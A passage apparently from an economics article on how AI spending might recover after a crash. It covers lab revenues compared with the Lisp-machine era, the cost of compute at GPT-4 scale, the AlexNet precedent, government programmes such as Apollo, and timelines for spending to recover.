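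The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is the biggest difference from the earlier AI winters. After adjusting for inflation, their combined revenue is about 90 times what the whole Lisp-machine industry was worth, so a complete collapse like the one in 1987 is hard to imagine. A crash like the one in telecoms is still possible, because the four big companies are spending more than five times the two labs' revenue.

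### What could restart progress

Researchers might find a new method using compute that nobody else wanted. Training a model with as much compute as GPT-4 would take about 17 million hours on an H100, assuming it runs at 40% of its maximum speed. That would cost about $35 million at $2 an hour but under $9 million at 50 cents, which a well-funded university group could raise. A much smaller precedent is AlexNet, an image-recognition system that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012 on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week. Its success started the present boom in neural networks. However, the benefits of some methods only appear in very large runs, which a university still couldn't afford.

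Governments could pay for those. Part of the credit for AlexNet belongs to a Canadian research programme that had supported neural network research since 2004, when few others would. Rivalry has also prompted public spending, as in 1983, when Britain and the United States both started large computing programmes in response to Japan's. Even an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme would be small by current standards. Apollo took about 0.4% of American output at its peak, and the same share today would be about $130 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. Governments may also have little to spare. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing their capacity to respond to shocks.

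Without a new method or a state programme, AI spending would recover only as company budgets grew with the economy. If spending halved and then rose 5% a year, it would take 14 years to return to its peak. The amount of compute bought each year would recover in less than two years if price-performance kept improving 1.4-fold a year, but a deep crash could slow that improvement too.
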